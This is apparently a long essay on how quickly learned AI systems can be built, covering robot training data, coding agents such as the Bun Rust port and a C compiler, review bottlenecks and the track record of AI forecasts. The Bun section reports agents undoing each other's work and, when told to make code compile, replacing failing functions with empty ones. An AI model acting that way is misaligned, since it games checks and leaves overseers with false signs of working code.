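A hand-held gripper with a camera costs far less than a robot and is easy to carry from place to place. Dobb-E's collectors used one in 216 settings, with an average of only 26 recordings in each. However, Khazatsky and colleagues point out that the camera records only what is near the wrist, and that a human arm can make movements the robot's arm can't copy exactly.

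Robot stations have become cheaper too. *MolmoAct2* describes a two-armed station built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $6,000. A thousand of them would cost less than $6 million, but each would need an operator. If every operator worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would record two million hours of data a year, or about 228 years' worth. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would come to $40 million a year, nearly seven times the price of the equipment.

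Some companies hope to collect data without using a robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how Tesla moved from teleoperation to filming workers as they fold T-shirts or pick things up, wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, also plans to teach its robots from first-person video of everyday life. A worker with cameras can do the job at normal speed, without learning to steer a robot.

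Existing video takes even less time to collect. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of which shows people cooking, folding and stacking. But software can only roughly estimate the position of each finger in space from a flat picture, and he doesn't expect researchers to solve this problem in the foreseeable future. His objection applies less to Tesla's recordings, which come from several cameras around a worker's head and should give better estimates than video from one camera.

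### NVIDIA's 36 hours

NVIDIA, which sells the computers and software that do the work, makes the boldest claim of fast collection. *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* says that NVIDIA generated training data for its humanoid robot model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and that people would have needed nearly three months. A press release reproduced in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Powers Humanoid Robot Industry With Cloud-to-Robot Computing Platforms for Physical AI* (2025) makes the same claim.

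NVIDIA's software starts with a real picture of the robot, and a model generates a video from it of the robot doing a new task. Another program then works out which movements would have produced that video, and the robot model trains on both the video and the movements.

Three months is about 2,190 hours, so the claimed reduction to 36 hours would make data collection about 60 times as fast. That doesn't include the time spent building the video model, training the robot model or testing the robot. If each development cycle also needs two weeks of training and three weeks of tests, cutting collection from 13 weeks to 36 hours would shorten the cycle from 18 weeks to just over five, making it about three and a half times as fast.

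As with labelling, the time a company saves depends on how many people it would otherwise have employed. NVIDIA says it generated 750,000 simulated recordings for an earlier version of GR00T in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than three years to record that much, but 50 people could do it in a little over three weeks if they lost no time to moving or repairing robots.

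The quality of the generated data matters more than these ratios. Goldberg warns that simulated handling can look realistic while being physically wrong, and the same is true of generated video. A model trained on videos of hammering has no measurements of how hard the hammer hit. Generated data may be good for showing a robot new rooms and objects, much as simulation helped RT-1, but poor for teaching it how tightly to grip.

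### How Goldberg gets to 100,000 years

Goldberg's estimate compares the data behind chatbots with the data available for robots. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says he worked out how long a person would need to read the text on the internet. His editorial also includes pictures and takes the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

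Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The reading time is

years = tokens / (tokens per word × words per minute × minutes per year)

Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute. At that speed, a person reading nonstop would read about 205 million tokens a year (1.3 × 300 × 525,960 minutes), so Goldberg's 100,000 years correspond to about 20 trillion tokens. Sawtell-Rickson estimates 100 million hours, which he gives as 20,000 years, though it is about 11,400 years without breaks. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, but the gap would still be very large.

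Goldberg estimated that the largest collection of robot data in 2025 contained about one year of data and took less than a year to make. Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours, or 1.14 years, fit this description. At a rate of one year of data per year, he calculated that collecting 100,000 years of data would take 100,000 years. By February 2026, Sawtell-Rickson attributed 40,000 hours of data, or 4.6 years, to an open NVIDIA robot model, though this figure may include data that didn't come from robots.

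The result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of collection:

| Rate of collection | Time to collect 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| Ambi's average, 5.5 years of data per year | About 18,000 years |
| 1,000 staffed stations, 228 years of data per year | About 440 years |
| One year of data in the first year, doubling annually | About 17 years |

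The last row is the most optimistic scenario, but it would require companies to record about 65,000 years of data in its final year. That would take 65,000 robots running nonstop, or nearly 290,000 stations staffed during office hours. Goldberg doesn't expect general-purpose robots to take 100,000 years, and he accepts that learning from data will eventually produce them. He uses the figure to argue for selling partly hand-engineered robots now, so that data collection grows with sales. His own company does this, so he has a stake in the advice.

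The blog essay reaches a much lower number. It aims for two trillion tokens, a tenth of what Goldberg's figure implies, and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot would need about 6,300 years, which the essay raises to 70,000 because much of a robot's day is wasted or repetitive. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 for human video:

70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years

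The last two steps are too generous. If a team has ten years of simulation and ten years of video for every year of robot data, it has 21 years of data altogether, not 100. The calculation should therefore be

70,000 / (1,000 × 21) = 3.3 years

This still agrees with the essay's conclusion that a billion-dollar project could collect the data within a few years. The same fleet would need about 33 years to reach Goldberg's target of 20 trillion tokens.

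Both calculations assume that a robot needs about as much data as a language model, which nobody has shown. Goldberg thinks robots will need more, because physical skills are more complex than text. A robot that only works in kitchens might need far less. DROID's results also suggest that well-chosen recordings can replace many repetitive ones.

### What video leaves out

Brooks objects to the kind of data being collected, so collecting more of the same kind wouldn't answer him. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, competes with humanoid robot companies for investors' money.

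He starts with speech, images and text, where learning has succeeded. In each field, engineers had already found ways to record the signal and send it to people far away. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs in order to understand it. A recording that a person can understand must contain the necessary information, so a network could learn from it. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and replay it to someone else, so nobody knows what a recording of touch should contain.

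Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long.

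The film is good evidence that touch makes handling faster and more reliable. It is weaker evidence that a robot needs touch, because the woman did eventually light the match. But unlike a robot trained only on video, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with her sense of touch intact.

Many useful jobs need less finesse than lighting a match. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, estimates that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to within one to three centimetres. This is enough for folding towels, where the robot can see whether it has a good grip. So Brooks's objection applies mainly to jobs such as fastening buttons or assembling small parts, which are common in the factories where humanoid makers hope to sell.

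Touch sensors may not be the obstacle for long. *Impatient for Results?*, an article on the trade site Asian Robotics Review, describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, about as many as Brooks gives for a human fingertip. But every recording made with an older hand lacks this touch data, so data collection has to start again.

Data from one robot may not be enough to train another, though it can help. When Brohan and colleagues trained their robot only on 209,000 successful grasps by a different make of arm, it failed every time it tried to pick objects from a bin. Adding those grasps to the robot's own data raised its success rate on this task from 22% to 39%.

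Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to record touch along with movement. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records touch through its sensors, while the person feels some of the force through the joints of the device. Brooks regards this as a step beyond video, but people still have to collect the data by hand.

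### Months of data, if the algorithm comes first

The research organisation Forethought accepts that present methods need too much data to automate the whole economy quickly. But its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems will first become better than people at AI research, then rapidly improve AI software inside data centres and find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. After that, companies could collect the data for most jobs in a few months.

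For each job, Forethought imagines 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would give about 300 years of work experience. At 170 working hours a month, this is 680,000 hours, or 78 years of continuous recording, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Goldberg's robot could do many jobs. A person can learn most manual jobs within three years, so 300 years would be enough even for an algorithm that needed 100 times as much experience.

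Collecting the recordings is therefore plausible, and the argument depends on finding an algorithm that learns from them efficiently enough. Forethought suggests several ways to find one, such as better training methods, models that keep learning while in use without retraining, and practice data that an AI generates from a few real examples. Human learning proves that such efficiency is possible. But Forethought also says that it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved, and that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. The few months of collection begin only after the algorithm has been found, just as AlphaZero's four hours of training began after years of work on Go.

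In response to doubts about moving from computers to the physical world, Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well even when trained networks don't. Its examples only partly support this. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for both chess and Go, but in both games it could generate its own practice data. The transformer, a network design invented for text, also works for robots. RT-1 is a transformer, but it still needed 17 months of demonstrations, so the design transferred without making the data easier to collect.

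Forethought's most striking example of transfer is human learning, which evolution shaped for life on the savannah and people now use for abstract mathematics. But its argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from the abstract to the physical, because an algorithm developed mostly on digital tasks would have to learn to use hands. Forethought notes that AI companies, unlike evolution, could deliberately test for this and keep the algorithms that pass.

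The essay doesn't discuss touch. Head cameras would record a carpenter's hands but not how hard they pressed, and an apprentice learns how hard to press by practising as well as watching. A robot could learn the same way, and it might need only weeks of practice if its algorithm learned as efficiently as a person and its hands had good enough touch sensors.

Testing candidate algorithms on real objects would also take longer than testing them on software. Brohan and colleagues used more than 3,000 trials to evaluate RT-1 and competing models. At 11,000 attempts a month, AutoRT's fleet would need about eight days for 3,000 trials, so testing 50 algorithms one after another would take more than a year. A fleet ten times as large could do it in about six weeks, but someone would have to build and maintain more than 200 robots.

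## Coding agents: hand-written software produced in days

Makers of robot hands have to wait for data because engineers can't easily write down how to fold a shirt. When engineers can write down how to do a job, the slow part has been writing and correcting the code, and coding agents now do much of that work. An agent is itself a learned system, but the programs it writes are explicit rules that engineers can read and change. The years that hand-engineered systems used to take are therefore an outdated baseline for judging how quickly learned systems can be developed.

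### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner started it in April 2021 and wrote the first version alone in a year, in a programming language called Zig. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines. Many of its bugs arose because a Zig programmer has to state when the program should release each piece of memory, and it is easy to forget this or do it twice. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) rejects many of these mistakes.

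Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand, with no time for other improvements. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with Claude, an AI model. That is about 33 times as fast, but the year is his guess, and he works for Anthropic, which makes and sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

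Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he had the agents translate all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing agents saw the new code without the first agent's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

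At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner ran about 50 of these workflows in total. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output, and when something went wrong he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. Agents spent about 12 more hours fixing compiler errors, which Sumner counted at roughly 16,000. Most of the remaining time went on Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written these tests in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run them unchanged on the new version. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

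The agents also caused problems that a human team probably wouldn't have. Two minutes into the full run, they started undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

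The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $55,000 for each year Sumner estimated an engineer would have needed to do it by hand. The new version fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since corrected. One of the new bugs, which the million checks had missed, came from a placeholder value of 64 that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

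The 11 days run until Sumner merged the new code into the main version, before the public release. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it on 17 June, 45 days after the work started, and the programmer Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. In mid-July Bun's developers still offered it to the public only as a preview, after 11 rounds of security review and 100 billion automated tests on the parts that read files. If the work is counted to 17 June, the port was about eight times as fast as a year of manual work, and the ratio is higher if that year also leaves out such checks.

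### A C compiler for $20,000

Bun's agents had an existing program to translate. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 agents the harder task of writing a C compiler from scratch without internet access. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most C compiler test suites.

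Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents with poor tests solve the wrong problem. Linux was particularly hard to test because it is one very large job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established free compiler, compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest. If Linux then worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, an agent could return some of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the suspect files each time would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten attempts. GCC provided the right answers automatically, as Stockfish did for its own network.

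The result was still a prototype. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, have bugs. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked. The compiler can't yet replace an ordinary one, so two weeks is not a development time in the sense used for the other systems.

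Both projects depended on earlier work, as learned weather forecasts depend on ERA5. Bun's Zig code specified what the Rust version should do, and its developers had been building the program and its tests since 2021. Carlini's agents had GCC and test suites that other people had written. A team with a new idea for a product has to decide what the software should do and write the tests itself. Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the C compiler's code. Willison (2026) highlights his points that rewriting and translating software are becoming jobs for AI and that design is becoming more important.

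### Programs that play games and control machines

Simulators and games can score programs automatically, so agents can also improve game-playing programs and robot controllers. Language models have already written reward functions for training walking robots, and they can write the controller itself through a similar cycle of drafting, testing and revising.

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) applies this to Craftax, a survival game that researchers use to test reinforcement learning. Instead of training a network, the researchers told a coding agent to improve a C program. The agent analysed how the program played and wrote instructions of 1,300 to 2,800 words for other agents. At one point the best program had reached the final level only a few times, so the researchers suggested starting from those games.

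In *AutoHarness* (2026), a fairly small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote Python programs to play 16 one-player text games, revising them up to 256 times. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2, playing the games directly, earned 0.844 with high reasoning and 0.635 without reasoning. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. The programs' lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is small, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times at that setting. Because GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose model, the result doesn't show that a written program would beat a network trained for one game, as AlphaZero was. Two-player games are much harder for this method because the program must anticipate an opponent.

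*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) more directly compares agent-style program writing with reinforcement learning, and claims "competitive performance". The programs are also much easier to interpret than a neural network. This could matter more than the time saved in writing them, because an engineer who can read a controller may find a dangerous rule before it makes the robot fall.

However, a simple search can sometimes write better programs than an agent. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with a search run on a laptop. The search listed every valid expression up to a certain size, discarded those that matched known bad patterns and tested the rest. It clearly beat Codex, which tested only about 540 programs per game on average. Agents were more useful when they proposed a program's overall structure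 and left the details to the search. For small controllers, a fast simulator may therefore help more than a capable agent. Evidence that written programs can rival specially trained networks is still limited.

### Faster training code, but no publishable research

Learned systems also need a lot of ordinary code, and agents can speed that up. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible without failing its correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

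Anthropic reported these figures for its own product. They depend on how inefficient the original program was, and they don't show how far a person could get in a week. Faster training would also save little time in many projects. In the hypothetical 50-week project used to illustrate the formula for development time, four training runs take a week each, so making them 52 times as fast would shorten the project to about 46 weeks.

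Anthropic also reports an experiment with a wider scope, on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored each method by

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak model's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

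Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

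The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from one software bug and some logistics, they needed no help with the engineering. But the researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the researchers, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

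There were only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result. The experiment suggests that agents can shorten each cycle of work on a new kind of learned system but may not reduce the number of cycles, because they are poor at judging which approach is worth pursuing.

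### More code than people can review

Most software projects fall somewhere between Bun's port and open research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

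Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer started and grew with use. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. The team argues that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

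Reviewing the code became the slow step. The company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

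The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure would not reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human attention in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 approved pull requests per quarter. People wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, including on code with no sign of AI use.

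The age of the code mattered too. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in collections of code started since 2022. In older collections, the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Bun's code was not new either, but its tests did much of the checking that people did at He's company.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage of the work for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. For those who adopted every generation of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, the increases were:

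| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both, the formula is

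output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26% unless H also grew. If agents took over more of the reviewing and releasing, the limit would rise, and agents are already starting to do so at He's company.

The study isn't a randomised experiment, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Releases are an imperfect measure of value. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data fit both explanations.

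## Forecasts of fast progress compared with what happened

Google's neural translation system went into service much sooner than the head of Google Translate had expected, while the million robotaxis Elon Musk predicted are years overdue. People can cite these cases for or against the view that learned systems will soon take months to build. Since 2021, several groups have published forecasts of AI progress with dates and numbers, and enough of these have come due to show how often they were wrong and whether they overestimated or underestimated progress.

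### What a forecast has to state

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what event it describes, by when, and how likely the forecaster thought it was. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. A single event reveals little about either of them, because a good forecaster who says 20% should see the event happen one time in five.

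Whether a forecast comes true depends on the standard of success as much as on the date. MATH is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions for comparing AI systems, drawn from school mathematics contests. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best MATH score on 30 June 2023 as 69.6%. A reader replied that a newer system had reached 84.3%, but that system could run its own code. The rules of the forecast ruled out calculators, because a short program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Whether a forecast of 80% for that autumn was right would therefore have depended on whether calculators were allowed.

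A forecast can be about a test score or a system in use. A laboratory can measure a score as soon as training ends. A system in use also has to pass validation (V in the formula for development time), and then someone has to install it, pay for it and take responsibility for its mistakes.

### Test scores that rose faster than forecasters expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best score on one of them, MATH, was 6.9% at the time, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. It reached 50.3%, a gain more than seven times as large as they had predicted. They had not expected the score to pass 50% until 2025.

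Almost all of that gain came from one model, Google's Minerva, which was published on the forecast's target date. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The miss was therefore less clear-cut than it looks, though a forecast that allowed for sudden jumps would have given a score of 50% more than a tiny chance. On the other three benchmarks, the forecasts were too low for a set of exam questions (57.1% expected, 67.5% reached), nearly right for recognising actions in video, and too high for recognising pictures altered to fool the network.

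Steinhardt had thought that experts like himself would do even worse, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast. A crowd forecast on the website Metaculus did about as well as he did. Generalist "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other subjects, did worse. In the first stage of a 2022 tournament, they gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, but it was well above 55% by June 2023. Steinhardt suspects that experts improved partly because the earlier opinions he had in mind came from hallway conversations, whereas the new ones were formal predictions with a little money at stake.

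The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school pupils, and solving four is sometimes enough for a gold medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who researches the risks of advanced AI, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works in the same field, gave more than 16%.

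Yudkowsky and Christiano also had to agree on what would count. They based the bet on a public challenge that required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky thought a real advance could fail on that formality, so he kept his probability only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal results. One reader doubted that this met the exact terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

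With odds of 8% and 16%, the Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Christiano preferred to count in bits. An event to which Yudkowsky had given twice the probability earns him

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

of credit, and if no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky won the comparison, but he too had thought gold unlikely. The result is also limited as evidence about AI in general, because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano described his odds as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He still said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

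A panel of experts similarly underestimated progress in computer programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as it had also found in earlier work on MATH and two other benchmarks.

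The gap is smaller than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 14% is about two. A reader of the survey pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved two problems that no earlier AI system had. The experts were too cautious, but the benchmark is too small to measure by how much.

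### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. For its article *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* ("AI has not done away with radiologists"), Xataka asked Spanish radiologists how the prediction had turned out.

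Hinton predicted that neural networks would read images better than radiologists by 2021, and he drew a conclusion about employment from this. The prediction about reading images has come partly true, several years late. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says that AI now reads emergency X-rays of chests, bones and joints about as well as an ordinary radiologist, but worse than a specialist in that kind of image.

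The conclusion about employment was wrong. José Luis del Cura, who heads a radiology department in San Sebastián, says that the number of radiologists has grown and demand for them has grown even more. Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports thousands of vacancies and salaries of about $571,000 by 2025. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. That is only about 0.8% a year, and it is itself a forecast. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, so their shortage is evidence of demand for scans but little evidence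 about whether AI can read them.

Learned systems have nevertheless spread widely in radiology. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, though authorisation doesn't show how many hospitals use them. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Kay Wu (2026) explains that these systems detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Some also draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu warns that a trainee who leaves a task to the machine without learning it can't tell when the machine is wrong.

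Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives a hypothetical case that explains why a better score doesn't make the doctor unnecessary. Suppose an AI finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90%. If they miss nodules independently of each other, both miss only

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

so together they find 99.5%. A hospital that dropped the radiologist would miss ten times as many nodules as one that kept both. In practice the two will often miss the same faint nodules, and each also raises false alarms, so the real benefit is smaller.

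Palazón says that AI currently creates more work than it saves, because it flags harmless features, such as a nipple on a chest X-ray, as possible tumours, and doctors then order more tests. Doctors also request more scans because scans have become faster and cheaper. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI committee of the Spanish radiology society, says that radiologists weigh an image against the patient's symptoms and history, and that European law requires a doctor to supervise AI in diagnosis. But the EU didn't adopt its AI law until 2024, so the law can't be the reason radiologists were still needed in 2021.

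According to Al Bayan, Hinton later said that he had meant one task, not the whole profession. That fairly describes what the networks can do, but his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if that task was nearly the whole job. Hospitals that had followed the advice in 2016 would have an even worse shortage of radiologists today.

### AI 2027 and its own grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over all programming at the leading company and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. The group made many of its predictions numerical so that it could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

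An event that the scenario places M months after its start should then arrive after

M / pace

months. At a pace of 0.65, 24 months become about 37. The group used this reasoning to move the advance to superintelligence from 2027 to a period between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then moved it again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down.

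Progress varied widely among the measures in the overall figure. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than predicted.

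The overall figure also depends on how the group calculated it. Fifteen predictions had numbers, and seven of these concerned computing power. A simple average of all fifteen gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The group averaged by category instead so that computing power would not dominate, which gave a lower figure. The result can also change if a forecaster chooses between versions of a forecast afterwards. On one important measure, the length of programming task that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in the group's model but 66% of the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

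In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% as its working figure. But it had removed the oldest predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the least accurate. The rise from 65% to 75% is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. The group also acknowledged that the scenario was less accurate about mid-2026, since China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

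The AI Futures Project deserves credit for making forecasts that could be proven wrong and for publishing its misses. Progress at 75% of the predicted speed is a much smaller error than Hinton's or Musk's. But the grades so far cover only the early part of the scenario, in which AI companies sell more products and raise scores on known tests. The boldest predictions are for 2027. The group has also clarified that its current forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible, so a delay caused by new regulation would not count as a miss.

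### Looking at every forecast in a set

These cases suggest that forecasters expect too little of test scores and too much of systems in use. A survey of 421 people allows a better test, because everyone answered the same questions in advance, whether or not the answers later became news. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research organisation compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

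| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
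| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

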